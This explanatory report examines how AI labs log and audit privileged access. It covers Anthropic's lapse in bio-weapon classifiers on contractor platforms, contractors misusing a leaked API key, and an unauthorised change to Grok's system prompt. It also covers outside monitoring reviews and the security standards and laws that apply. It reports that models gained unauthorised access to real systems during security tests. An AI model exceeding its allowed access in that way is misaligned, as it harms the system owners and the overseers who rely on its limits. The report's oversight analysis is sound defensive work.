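Anthropic runs *classifiers*, programs that block requests for help with biological weapons. From May 2025 to April 2026, these classifiers didn't run on traffic from the platforms where outside contractors rate and test Anthropic's models. The Next Web reports that about 50,000 people had access through these platforms and generated about 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, many with screening that couldn't have stopped even a low-level threat.

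The cause was a setting, meant only for internal use, that turned off both the blocking and the logging of anything the classifiers would have flagged. The list of flags for these platforms would therefore have been empty whether or not a contractor had asked a dangerous question. A single planted test request, like the planted logins an auditor can use for SSH, would have revealed the problem.

Anthropic still had the raw transcripts, so it could look for misuse afterwards. It used Claude Sonnet 5 to examine every message people sent in the period, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high-risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 came from *red-teaming*, in which testers deliberately try to get harmful answers, and 62 came from neither. Staff read all 62, plus 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations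 could have served either a harmless or a harmful purpose.

The weakest part of this review is its treatment of red-teaming. Anthropic writes that before April 2026 someone with bad intentions could probably have got a job at one of its vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have given them what they needed. Their harmful requests would have looked like ordinary red-teaming. Staff read only 30 of the roughly 378 flagged red-teaming transcripts. By the same formula that gives the upper bound for a clean sample of sessions, up to about 9.5% of the 378 (some 36 transcripts) could still have been clearly concerning. Staff could have read the remaining 348 or so in a few days.

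Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short and help with a biological weapon would take many long ones. But it also concludes that there is now "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us" in its controls. Anthropic hadn't considered these platforms as a source of risk in its February report, and it has since raised its assessment of the risk at that time from very low to low.

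Access systems can have the same fault, for example in emergency accounts. A lab can reduce the danger by giving a control and its log separate settings, and by recording changes to either setting on a system that neither one affects. Most SSH logging has no equivalent of the retained transcripts. If a server fails to record a login and nobody recorded the session or the network traffic, the lab can't reconstruct it later.

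### The key that contractors weren't meant to have

In a second failure on the same contractor platforms, a few contractors at data-labelling vendors exploited a flaw to get an *API key*, a secret code that programs send to identify the account making a request. They used it to run models outside their assigned work. The key worked for several weeks. For about two of those weeks, it gave access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the classifiers that block biological weapons requests.

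Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip in April 2026. It contained the access within 90 minutes of the tip and fixed the flaw the same day. It says nobody obtained model weights or customer data. The company responded quickly once it was told, but its own detection had missed the problem for several weeks.

Misuse of a valid key looks like ordinary use, as it would with a stolen SSH certificate. But the contractors used models they weren't assigned, so Anthropic might have noticed on the first day if it had compared the models each vendor was supposed to use with those it did use. A lab can do a similar check for SSH by matching every session to an approval for that machine.

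### The search that missed a fourth incident

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic reported that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents during security tests. It had removed the models' usual safeguards against hacking for these tests, which were supposed to run without internet access. A mistake in an outside company's test environment had left them connected to the internet.

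A letter from the office of US Rep. Casar says that the earliest incident happened in April and went unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic began examining its test transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. The letter concludes that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggests its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. Anthropic partly concedes this, saying that its security work in the spring overlooked evaluations, especially third-party ones, and that for most of them it only reviewed a sample of transcripts afterwards.

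The July search covered roughly 141,000 transcripts (141,006 in thezvi's account). In August, while collecting files for an outside review, Anthropic found a fourth incident in a set of transcripts that the search had left out. The company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts.

The first search missed the fourth incident because its list of transcripts was incomplete, though it may have examined every transcript on the list correctly. Checking the same 141,006 runs again could not have found the incident. Anthropic found it because somebody had to assemble the files for a different purpose. The fictional lab has the same problem when it measures its logging against an inventory that omits a new cluster. An auditor can look for such omissions by asking two teams to list the same records separately and comparing the lists.

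A search of 481 million transcripts makes it less likely that another incident has gone unnoticed in them, but it can't find incidents in runs that nobody recorded. In April, Anthropic said it logged all of the runs in one major stage of training but only "most" evaluation runs.

### An unauthorised change to Grok

xAI's best-known incident is a change to a production system that bypassed review. On 14 May 2025, its chatbot Grok began to bring up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations on the social network X. Users noticed within hours. xAI said that at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time, someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's *system prompt*, the standing instructions that a chatbot receives before each conversation, and had circumvented the company's review process.

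xAI evidently had some record of the change, since it could give the time to within a few minutes. It didn't publicly name the person responsible or explain how they had avoided review. This was also the second such case that year. In February, an xAI co-founder had blamed an employee for changing the prompt without approval, so that Grok ignored sources accusing Elon Musk and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation.

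A few sentences added to Grok's prompt altered what it told users, and nobody needed to steal weights or change the model. The person who added them may not have logged in to an inference machine, so even a perfect SSH log could have had no entry for the change. An auditor would need the prompt's history and the approval for each version, and would look for a version in production without one.

xAI promised additional checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, and a monitoring team on duty around the clock. It also began to publish Grok's system prompts. Outsiders can now see when the published prompt changes and object to what it contains. They can't confirm that the production machines use the published text.

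### What outsiders have been able to check

Outside reviews of AI labs have so far concentrated on models and on the monitoring of agents, and there is little public evidence about human access. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, has had some of the deepest access of any outside reviewer. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* covers part of Anthropic's February 2026 report. For that review, METR had a version of the report with five passages that aren't in the public one, a draft of an internal review, and the company's answers to more than two dozen questions. METR tried to indicate which of its conclusions depended on evidence that readers can't see.

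In early 2026, a METR staff member also spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in Anthropic's agent monitoring and found several new ones, some of which Anthropic has fixed. None was as severe as those the company already knew about, though thezvi points out that this means Anthropic was already aware of something worse. METR tested OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents too, and reported gaps in October 2026.

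METR's access went further that month at Anthropic, where it had employee-level access and used internal data to assess how much AI was speeding up the company's research. In the published assessment, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. The public therefore has to trust METR's judgement of that evidence, which is still better than having only the company's.

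An outsider with a typical employee's permissions could read internal discussions and interview staff, which would be a good way to learn about exemptions that no policy mentions. But most employees can't read the security team's gateway logs or the cloud provider's host logs. To test the claim about the twelve engineers, the outsider would also need the connection records and permission to compare them.

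Anthropic chooses most of what its reviewers see. In April 2026, it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of its Risk Reports and to approve the choice of reviewers, but the Trust did not request one for the August report. Casar's office objects that outsiders can't test the company's account of the July incidents while Anthropic withholds the logs. Releasing the logs in full could expose vulnerabilities in other organisations' systems, so the most practical compromise may be to let a reviewer read them in confidence.

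The company has also committed to embedding independent evaluators, who would have deeper access to its models and internal information than outside evaluators usually get. Anthropic set itself a deadline of 15 December 2026 to propose how governments could support such access, including who would pay the evaluators and how to protect their independence. If embedded evaluators can enter sensitive systems, the lab will have to add them to its access lists and log what they do, preferably in a record that both sides can read and neither can edit.

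## What do SOC 2, ISO 27001 and NIST controls assure?

Few customers can send their own auditor into an AI lab, so most rely on audits the lab has already paid for. Anthropic reported in May 2025 that it had a SOC 2 Type 2 report and an ISO 27001 certificate, and that its security programme also used standards from NIST 800-53. These are three different kinds of document, though companies often list them together.

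| Name | What it is | Who checks | What a customer can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST SP 800-53 | A catalogue of security controls | Nobody, unless a contract or another programme requires it | The catalogue itself |
| ISO/IEC 27001 | A standard for managing information security | A certification body | A certificate stating its scope |
| SOC 2 | An opinion on a company's own controls | An independent accounting firm | A report with test results, usually in confidence |

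A lab could do well on all three without anyone having checked who logged in to its inference machines in March.

### What NIST's catalogue demands

NIST's catalogue contains more than a thousand controls and optional additions, and organisations choose the ones that fit their risks. Many have blanks for the organisation to fill in. As FedRAMP's *Access Control (AC)* shows, the account management control, AC-2, requires an organisation to review its accounts but leaves the frequency blank, so a lab that chose to review them every three years would meet that requirement.

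Five controls matter most for privileged access. The last column gives the nearest controls in the ISO standards.

| NIST control | What it demands | What the organisation decides | Nearest ISO controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC-2, account management | Approve, monitor, review and remove accounts | Who approves, how often to review, how fast to react when someone leaves | 8.2, privileged access rights |
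| AC-6(9), privileged functions | Log each use of a privileged function | Which functions count as privileged | 8.15, logging; 8.18, privileged utility programs |
| AU-2, event logging | Choose the events to log and justify the choice | The events, and how often to reconsider them | 8.15 |
| AU-6, log review | Look for unusual activity and report it | How often, what counts as unusual, who hears about it | 8.15 |
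| AU-9, log protection | Prevent unauthorised reading, changes and deletion, and raise an alert if they happen | Who receives the alert | 8.15 and 8.2 |

myctrl.tools' *AC-6 (09) Least Privilege* gives NIST's reason for logging privileged functions, which is that it can reveal misuse by insiders and by outsiders who have taken over an account. AU-2 is more useful to an auditor than its blanks suggest, because the organisation has to explain why the events it logs are enough to investigate an incident. If the fictional lab logs SSH logins but not serial console sessions, the auditor can ask to see that explanation.

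Other programmes specify some of the details left open. FedRAMP, which authorises cloud services for US federal agencies, sorts the controls into classes, with the most controls in Class D. According to FedRAMP's *Audit and Accountability (AU)*, only Class D requires an organisation to store logs on a separate system and protect them cryptographically. No class requires session recording, or two people's approval to delete logs or run privileged commands. A lab that requires two people to approve access to weights therefore exceeds FedRAMP's requirements in this respect. FedRAMP's *Monitoring, Logging, and Auditing* (2026), part of the rules launched in June 2026, also lists temporary, on-request access to log data as optional.

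FedRAMP's rule for which machines must generate logs is nearly circular. NIST's log generation control, AU-12, leaves the machines unspecified, and FedRAMP fills the blank with at least all components "where audit capability is deployed/available". A machine that could send logs but doesn't should count as "available". But a lab that relied on the word "deployed" could leave out the 60 machines on its inventory that send no logs, and its coverage would then be 100% by definition.

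Classes C and D also require organisations to compare logs from different systems, with the stated aim of "organization-wide situational awareness". A lab could meet this requirement by searching all its logs for signs of attack, without reconciling the gateway's connections with the servers' logins.

One control in Class D requires "irrefutable evidence" that an individual, or a program acting for them, performed certain actions. If this is taken literally, no SSH login record could meet the requirement for a person, because it doesn't show who was at the keyboard.

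In its notes on AC-2, NIST also allows emergency accounts to be activated without the normal approval process. It treats rarely used "accounts of last resort" separately, and these have no automatic expiry date. A break-glass account that has existed for years can therefore comply with the control, so the auditor still has to check whether anyone used it.

The catalogue is meant for any kind of system, and researchers have drafted additions to it for AI labs. NIST's separate guidance on SSH, Internal Report 7966, is more specific about logins. In it, Ylonen and colleagues recommend that every SSH server log key fingerprints, and that no key from a test system give access to a production system. They suggest watching the logs for 6 to 12 months before deleting keys that seem unused, because some programs, such as disaster recovery tools, rarely log in.

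They also accept that a complete inventory of private keys is infeasible, because a key is small enough to print on paper and type back in. The realistic goal is a complete list of the public keys that servers accept. They recommend a comprehensive audit of keys to assess risk, but consider a representative sample enough to test whether the approval process works. A sample audit could pass while a forgotten root key remained on `infer-07`.

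The report is guidance, so nobody issues certificates for following it. According to the report, most organisations' assessment programmes left out SSH keys in 2015.

### What an ISO 27001 certificate covers

ISO/IEC 27001 sets requirements for an *information security management system*, which is how a company assesses its risks, chooses controls, checks whether they work and corrects those that don't. The company lists its controls in a *statement of applicability* and has to justify leaving out any of the 93 in the standard's annex. A certification body examines the system, normally issues a three-year certificate, and returns each year for a smaller audit.

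The annex's controls are short. One requires a company to restrict and manage privileged access, and another requires it to produce, store, protect and analyse logs. ISO/IEC 27002 gives detailed advice on each control, but a company can be certified without following all of it. As with NIST's catalogue, the company decides which events to log and how often to review access.

Companies often use tables called *crosswalks* to show that meeting one standard also meets part of another, but the matches are only approximate. The Art of Service's *FedRAMP Moderate* matches a NIST control on who may manage logging to ISO controls 8.2, 8.3 and 8.15 in one list and to 8.2 and 8.18 in another, though both lists refer to the same set of ISO controls. The NIST control is also narrower than any of its matches. A lab could restrict privileged access in general without limiting which privileged users can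 administer the log server.

An ISO 27001 certificate contains no test results. Its most useful line for a customer is the scope. If the scope is "operation of the customer API", it may leave out research clusters that hold copies of the same weights. The customer can ask for the statement of applicability to see which controls the lab chose. The certificate is reasonable evidence that the lab has a routine for finding and fixing its own weaknesses, which should improve its access controls over several years, but it is almost no evidence of how well those controls worked in a particular month.

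### A SOC 2 test of production access

SOC 2 gives a customer much more detail. AICPA, the American accountants' body that created it, calls it an "assertion-based" examination in *SOC 2 Reporting on an Examination of Controls at a Service Organization*. Management describes its system and asserts that its controls work, and an accounting firm tests the assertion. The controls have to meet AICPA's criteria, which include authorising users before giving them credentials and limiting their access to what their role requires, but the company chooses how to meet the criteria.

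AI labs usually share these reports only in confidence, but OneTrust (2025), which sells privacy and compliance software, has a full one covering October 2024 to September 2025 on its website.

Suppose the fictional lab commissions a similar report for October 2025 to September 2026. The test of production access could go like this:

1. Management describes the inference platform and its controls. One control is that a manager approves every grant of production access before it begins.
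2. Management chooses the scope. Security is the basic category, and the lab can add availability, confidentiality, privacy or processing integrity. It leaves its research clusters out.
3. The auditor asks for the *population*, a list of every grant of production access in the period. The lab's query returns 140.
4. To check that the list is complete, the auditor watches an engineer run the query, reads its filters and compares the row counts. The auditor also picks several people known to have received access and looks for them in the list.
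5. The auditor draws a random sample of 25 grants and compares the time of each approval with the time the access began.
6. In 24 cases the approval came first. In the other, an engineer had access two days early. This is an *exception*, and the auditor investigates its cause, whether it was isolated, and perhaps whether the engineer logged in during those two days.
7. The auditor combines this result with the tests of the other controls and gives an opinion.

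The fourth step is the most important for finding unseen access, but it can be difficult even at a well-organised company. GitLab gives its auditors lists of production servers from several cloud projects. For four of these projects, the query returns only machines with "manager" in their names, probably because the rest are short-lived machines that run users' jobs. In 2021, two other systems ran on single machines at a different cloud provider, and staff had to look them up separately. An auditor who checked only that each query ran correctly would not have noticed if staff had forgotten to include those two systems.

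An auditor can find exceptions and still give an *unmodified* (clean) opinion if the problems aren't serious enough to affect the overall conclusion. A *qualified* opinion is favourable except for a stated problem, and an *adverse* opinion means the problems are both serious and widespread. A *disclaimer* means the auditor gives no opinion, usually because there wasn't enough evidence. Since a clean opinion can accompany exceptions, a customer needs to read the test results too, which fill nearly 40 pages in OneTrust's report. Management's responses to exceptions belong in a separate part, which the auditor has not tested.

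A lab can pass this test even when its public claim is false. For example, the grant that let the contractor log in from 9 to 19 March is one of the 140, so it has an 18% chance of being in the sample. If the auditor does draw it, it will still pass as long as a manager approved it in time. The control requires a manager's approval but doesn't mention the list of twelve engineers, so the auditor has no reason to check the grant against that list.

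### Type 1 and Type 2, reasonable and limited assurance

A Type 2 report, like OneTrust's, covers whether controls worked over a period, while a Type 1 report covers only whether management designed them suitably as of one date. METR's *System and Organization Controls Report (SOC 2® Type 1)* (2025) covers the platform on which it runs its tests, as of 1 August 2025. The auditor signed the opinion four and a half months later. METR's description includes quarterly access reviews. The auditor concluded that the controls were suitably designed to meet METR's commitments if they operated effectively, so the opinion doesn't show whether anyone carried out a review. A Type 1 report is a sensible first step for an organisation of about 30 people, but it provides very little evidence about past access.

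Both types of SOC 2 report give *reasonable assurance*, a high but not absolute level of confidence. In a *limited assurance* engagement, the accountant does less work, relying mainly on questions and comparisons, and concludes only that nothing came to their attention to suggest a problem. A limited assurance report therefore gives a customer less assurance than a SOC 2 report.

Reasonable assurance also appears twice in a SOC 2 opinion. OneTrust's controls had to give reasonable assurance that it would meet its commitments, and its auditors sought reasonable assurance that the controls did so. One commitment is to disclose customers' confidential information only to employees and authorised users who need it. The opinion therefore means that the system should usually keep the wrong people out, not that it always did.

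An accountant could instead examine the lab's claim about March directly. The international standard for such work, ISAE 3000, requires the accountant to check first whether the criteria are suitable and the necessary evidence is obtainable, as Zhao notes. The lab's original sentence would probably fail that check. The narrower claim about SSH logins could pass if the gateway's records had survived, and the resulting opinion would answer the customer's question much better than a SOC 2 report.

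### How a clean report can miss access

An audit can miss privileged access most simply when the access happens on a system outside its scope. METR's report leaves out developers' test environments and non-production accounts. This is normal, and may be harmless if they contain nothing sensitive. But a research cluster at an AI lab can hold the same weights as the production machines, so the customer should ask where all copies of the weights are.

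Cloud providers are usually outside the scope too. Schneider Downs' *How Subservice Organizations Are Presented in SOC Reports* explains that under the *carve-out method*, the company's description lists the services a provider performs and the types of control the company expects there, but the auditor doesn't test those controls. OneTrust carved out Microsoft's cloud, and METR carved out Amazon's. In both cases, the auditor's opinion depends on the provider having operated the controls the company assumed. If a Microsoft administrator had copied a disk, OneTrust's auditor would have had no reason to see the record.

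Management can choose the *inclusive method* instead, which brings the provider's relevant controls into the examination. A large cloud provider is unlikely to agree to this for each of its customers. AICPA has a separate examination of a company's whole cybersecurity programme. According to a comparison published by the US Department of Labor (2022), management's description for that examination must cover all controls in the programme, including those that other companies perform.

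In practice, the customer has to read the provider's report as well. Microsoft's *System and Organization Controls (SOC) 3* states that its cloud services have their own SOC 2 Type 2 audits, and describes SOC 3 as a short public version of the report with management's assertion and the auditor's opinion. SOC 3 leaves out the individual tests, so the full report is worth requesting.

The provider's report lists *complementary user entity controls*, which customers have to operate for the provider's controls to be sufficient. A cloud provider would normally assume that the lab decides who can open a serial console or create a snapshot. If the lab's auditor treats those functions as part of the carved-out provider, nobody tests whether Jonas should have access to them.

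A company's description of its system can easily mislead readers about who is responsible for what. OneTrust's description says that OneTrust is responsible for configuring its infrastructure in Microsoft's cloud, except for the operating systems of its database servers. METR's description says that Amazon is responsible for "designing and configuring" METR's system architecture. Cloud providers normally leave most of that work to customers, so METR's wording may just be imprecise, but a careful reader would ask METR who sets the access rules.

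If the fictional lab's auditor samples machines from the inventory that omits the new cluster, no sample, however large, will include that cluster's machines. To check that the inventory is complete, the auditor would need evidence beyond the lab's own query.

Samples are also too small to reliably catch rare errors. Even a sample of 25 with no errors is compatible with an error rate of about 11%. Some controls don't operate at all during the audit period. If nobody opened the vault with the emergency password, the auditor can't test whether the alert would have worked. Schellman, which audited OneTrust, says the AICPA's updated guidance covers how to treat such controls, including how they might affect the auditor's opinion. A customer who sees "did not operate" beside emergency access should ask how the lab knows that nobody used it.

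According to BDO's *Navigating Changes to the SOC 2 Guide*, management's description in a SOC 2 report has to cover identified incidents that resulted from ineffective controls or caused a significant failure to meet commitments. A customer could therefore learn about incidents the company never made public, but not about intrusions that nobody noticed.

In both reports, the auditors warn that people can make mistakes and circumvent controls. An audit can also find that a company's controls are generally effective while exceptions remain, as they did at Anthropic in 2025.

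### What these audits are good for

These audits are much better at finding missing basic controls than hidden intruders. They reveal former staff who can still log in, and approval processes that are missing or that engineers ignore. Fixing these problems is mostly dull work that a fast-growing company can easily postpone, and an annual audit sets a deadline for it.

Audits also create evidence, such as GitLab's signed and dated permission lists. Without a compliance programme, many companies would overwrite last quarter's list. An auditor investigating the contractor's access in March would find the old lists useful, even if they were made for another purpose.

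Outside auditors can help improve controls as well as test them. Anthropic says that early third-party audits of its ASL-3 plans produced important suggestions for improving the design, though this is the company's own account and it gives no details. Outside experts can be most useful at that stage, before engineers have built on a flawed design.

For a customer, a lab with a clean SOC 2 Type 2 report is a better prospect than one that has never been audited, because the report makes it more likely that approvals, reviews and logs exist. The customer still has to ask whether those logs cover every machine and access route.

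### Do certified companies have fewer breaches?

It is hard to measure whether audits prevent breaches. Companies that seek certificates may already take security more seriously than others, which would make certification look more effective than it is. They may also be larger targets, or have better logs and so notice more breaches, which would make certification look less effective.

Audited companies can still suffer serious failures. Microsoft's cloud services had SOC 2 audits, which didn't prevent the 2023 email intrusion or the 2024 loss of security logs. We can't infer from these cases how many breaches the audits did prevent.

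Kwon and Johnson (2018), in *Meaningful Healthcare Security*, made a fairer comparison by matching similar US hospitals. Some had attested that they met federal standards for electronic health records, which included protecting patients' data. These hospitals had fewer breaches by outsiders at first, but the improvement didn't continue the following year. Accidental breaches by staff rose at first and later fell. The study found no link between attestation and malicious breaches by insiders.

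The hospitals largely vouched for themselves, so the results may not apply to SOC 2 or ISO 27001. But the finding about malicious insiders is what one would expect from how auditors test access, because an insider who steals data often has access that a manager properly approved.

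## What do AI-specific standards and laws require?

SOC 2, ISO 27001 and NIST's catalogue apply to almost any company that uses computers. Since 2024, researchers, standards bodies and lawmakers have also written rules specifically for AI labs. These rules put more emphasis on model weights and insiders, and some would change how engineers work. None yet gives auditors a way to establish that a lab's access logs are complete.

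### RAND's five security levels

Much of the vocabulary comes from RAND's 2024 report on protecting model weights, which drew on interviews with 32 experts. It defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the attackers a lab could probably keep out. Each level adds minimum measures to those of the levels below.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some measures it adds on access and records |
|---|---|---|
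| SL1 | Amateurs | Access control for sensitive assets, and an access log |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Hardware security keys, logs of all sensitive interactions, tracking of copies of the weights |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Approval by several people, restricted interfaces to the weights, an insider threat programme |
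| SL4 | Most operations by leading state hackers | Hardware protection for monitoring logs, alerts on anomalies in them, occasional integrity tests of employees |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, and supervised access for everyone |

For an engineer like Hanna, the biggest change comes at SL3. A lab at SL2 logs what she does with the weights, but its defences aren't meant to stop her, and RAND warns that insiders are one of the biggest risks to such a lab. At SL3 she could no longer open the weights files as root. She would work through a restricted program that might let her restart the model or measure its speed but would make copying the weights difficult.

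SL4 protects the logs in hardware, which would make it much harder for Hanna to edit them afterwards, but RAND's list of measures has no test for missing entries.

The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. Some also wanted to cut the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens, which others thought unnecessary or unworkable. The fictional lab's twelve engineers would satisfy the stricter group, but only if the lab had also dealt with people like Jonas, who can give themselves access.

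RAND describes its benchmarks as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". A customer who hears that a lab has reached SL3 should therefore ask who assessed it and which measures they tested. RAND also warns that strong protection in one place doesn't make up for a gap elsewhere, such as a less secure copy of the weights.

In a later report, RAND extended the levels to *algorithmic insights*, the ideas and techniques behind a model. These can leak through a conversation or a visible screen, so even a perfect record of who accessed the machines would miss some leaks.

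### A draft standard for SL5

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) turns the highest security level, SL5, into detailed requirements. The March 2026 text, version 0.1, is a preliminary draft from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that wants labs to have the option of reaching SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Security leaders from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed but don't necessarily endorse all of it.

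Security Level 5 (SL5) is meant to protect against attackers comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, a page from the task force's parent organisation, the Institute for Security and Technology, says that labs' current best practices fall short of SL5. It predicts that, on their current course, labs will automate AI research before they reach that level.

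The draft is an *overlay*, which takes controls from an existing catalogue and adds instructions for a particular setting. It covers 43 controls from NIST's catalogue, in ten families. Several would transform privileged access:

- Systems that use the weights run in isolated networks called *Weight Enclaves*, each inside a single building. Only tested and signed code can run there, and interactive coding environments are banned.
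- Two people must authorise critical operations. For operations on the weights, at least one of them must be a custodian with the highest of five clearance levels.
- Only people with that clearance may enter the secure rooms without an escort, and two authorised people must always be present.
- The lab repeats its background checks every 18 months for the lowest level and every 13 months for the highest.
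- Monitoring also increases with clearance, from periodic checks to intensive monitoring of what custodians do on restricted systems.

Under these rules, Hanna could hardly log in to an inference machine and type commands as root. She would have to write a fix, have it tested and signed, and deploy it. The auditor would spend less time checking login entries and more time checking who approved which code, as with machines that receive the weights only after attestation.

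The draft contains no controls from NIST's audit and accountability family, which covers logging. It mentions logging only in passing, for example in the rules on escorted visitors and on checking which code the chips are running, and it doesn't cover testing whether a log is complete. Thiergart and colleagues started with measures that take years to prepare, such as secure buildings and new security features in chips. This order is sensible because adding electromagnetic shielding to a finished building is much harder than changing log settings, which a lab can do in an afternoon. They leave most other controls to later revisions, which will build on US Defense Department requirements.

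An incomplete log would be less dangerous if hardware enforced a limit on outgoing data, like the one Anthropic uses, because stealing the weights would then be impractically slow "even if attempts go undetected". This works only if the weights are much larger than the outputs the lab needs to send out, and it doesn't stop an insider from altering a model or reading users' questions.

The network that contains the enclaves would have no connection to the outside world, but the lab would have to keep checking that this was true. Many classified US government networks run automated tests for unintended connections to the internet. One expert told RAND that such networks had about 300 unintended communications a year.

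Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge several unresolved problems. Private companies can't carry out the background checks that governments can, so the strictest vetting might need government help. Privacy laws in California and Illinois might restrict the monitoring of staff. Under their draft, the lab's own security chief would certify its secure facilities, and they ask whether this provides meaningful assurance. A customer would have good reason to doubt it, because the security chief would also be responsible for those facilities.

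### Guidance for AI data centres

NIST published a draft of its own, Special Publication 800-239, on 27 July 2026 and took comments until 25 September. In *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, Guo and Tomlinson (2026) divide a data centre into zones for computing, storage, access and management, then describe the threats to the data centre. They count AI agents as insiders because the agents act autonomously.

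They also criticise audits that rely on snapshots of a system, because AI systems change too often. They want automatic, real-time logging wherever people or programs touch data, and detailed reports on administrators' access. The logging mustn't slow the computing down, which is difficult at this scale.

Scale also makes auditing harder. Guo and Tomlinson write that hardware in the largest AI data centres fails daily and sometimes hourly. If `infer-07` stops sending its "still running" messages for 40 minutes, it may have broken, or somebody may have turned off its logging. The lab needs repair records to tell which happened.

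The draft has no test for missing log entries. Its closest recommendation is to build continuous compliance checks into a data centre from the start. A monthly comparison of gateway and server logs would qualify as such a check, but the lab would have to devise it itself. Guo and Tomlinson leave personnel and physical security to a related project.

The guidance is voluntary for private companies. The law firm Wiley Rein points out in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026) that earlier NIST publications became part of government procurement rules and contracts, and that this one could too. A lab that sells to the US government may then have to follow it.

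The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) looks for gaps in the standards that labs already use, including SOC 2, ISO 27001 and NIST's catalogue. It concludes that these standards work well in ordinary data centres but that nobody designed them for training frontier models. The analysis covers data centres with one owner and one user.

Two of its findings matter for access records. First, an intruder can spread from one machine to many through the systems that manage a cluster, such as the small controllers on each server and the software that updates them. The foundation recommends isolating the management network and treating it as one of the most sensitive in the building. Second, the chips in a training cluster exchange so much data that ordinary monitoring tools may not keep up, and their internal network has no obvious place to install them.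 An auditor may therefore be unable to get an independent record of traffic inside the cluster. Monitoring still works at a gateway to the cluster, because few people and programs need to pass through it.

The foundation also draws attention to *checkpoints*, portable copies of a model's weights that a lab saves during training so that it can resume after a fault. A lab that logs access to its inference machines but not to its checkpoint storage could miss a theft of the weights. The foundation's recommendations include strong access controls for that storage but don't explain how to show that the access records are complete.

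The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, publishes the AI Controls Matrix, a catalogue of 243 controls with auditing guidelines. Open Security Architecture's *CSA AI Controls Matrix v1.0.3* estimates that NIST's catalogue covers 74.4% of an average control's requirements, with only two controls poorly covered. These are expert judgements, so the decimal place means little, but a lab that already follows NIST's catalogue would have less work to do to meet the Matrix's requirements.

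The Alliance's older cloud catalogue, on which it built the AI one, requires that even privileged users cannot change the logging system's records and that no one can switch off logging alone. This protects entries from tampering and makes deliberate gaps harder to create. Under the auditing guidelines, the auditor mainly checks policies and evidence that people follow them, which is a weak way to find a login that left no entry.

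Any of these documents could fill the gap with one short control. It could require a lab to check each month that every gateway connection has a matching server login and that every server login has a matching gateway connection. It could also require unannounced test logins through every known route. The lab would keep a count of unmatched entries and undetected test logins for its auditor. Labs could do all of this with their current software.

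### What the law requires

A law can require a lab to have security controls, to describe them, or to let an independent party check them. Lawmakers in the EU, California and New York have done much more to require controls and descriptions than to require independent checks.

| | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Having controls | Adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure | The lab chooses its controls, then has to follow its own published framework | Similar to California |
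| Describing them | Mainly to the EU's AI Office | To the public, with redactions | To the public, with redactions |
| Independent checks | The Code provides for outside security reviews | Not required | Not required |
| Start date | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

The EU's AI Act has the most demanding security duty. It applies to developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and the European Commission can fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

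Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. That chapter requires a lab to set a security goal that takes insiders into account, run background checks on people who could reach unreleased weights, and limit how many people can access the weights without a restricted interface.

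The most useful item for an auditor is a register of every device and location that stores the weights. An auditor could compare this register with the list of machines that send logs to find any cluster missing from that list. The Code also requires a lab to audit, at least every six months, who is authorised to access the weights. Like other periodic access reviews, this misses permissions that are granted and revoked between two reviews.

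A lab that signs the Code may replace many of the listed measures with others that achieve the same aims. This chapter requires no protection for a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download.

California's SB 53 is mainly a transparency law. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how they secure unreleased weights against people inside and outside the company. A company whose framework promised only a yearly access review could comply by doing one a year.

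The framework must also describe how the company uses outside assessors. An earlier version of the bill would have required yearly independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement. The law does forbid materially false statements about whether a company follows its framework, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation, and protects certain employees who report dangers. An engineer who knows that some accounts are exempt from logging might therefore do more to expose a false claim than any inspection the law provides for.

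New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and amended in 2026, broadly follows California's law. It gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California, and creates an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee the companies. Like California's law, it doesn't require an independent audit of access records.

If someone stole the fictional lab's weights on 9 March but hadn't yet used them to hurt anybody, a lab that had signed the EU Code would have to report the theft within five days of learning about it. California requires a report of unauthorised access to weights only if it results in death or injury. The contractor's login on 12 March probably wouldn't be reportable under either set of rules, because a manager had given the contractor access.

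All these deadlines start when the company learns of an incident. If a thief's login left no entry in the logs, the lab may never learn of the theft and so never have to report it. Reporting duties are therefore least effective at labs with the poorest logs, unless a regulator also requires those labs to test their logging.

### Four levels of assurance

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that auditors provide the missing independent check. The auditors would get deep access to a lab's confidential information, verify its safety and security claims, and publish conclusions that outsiders could rely on. The audits would cover the whole company, including models it uses only internally.

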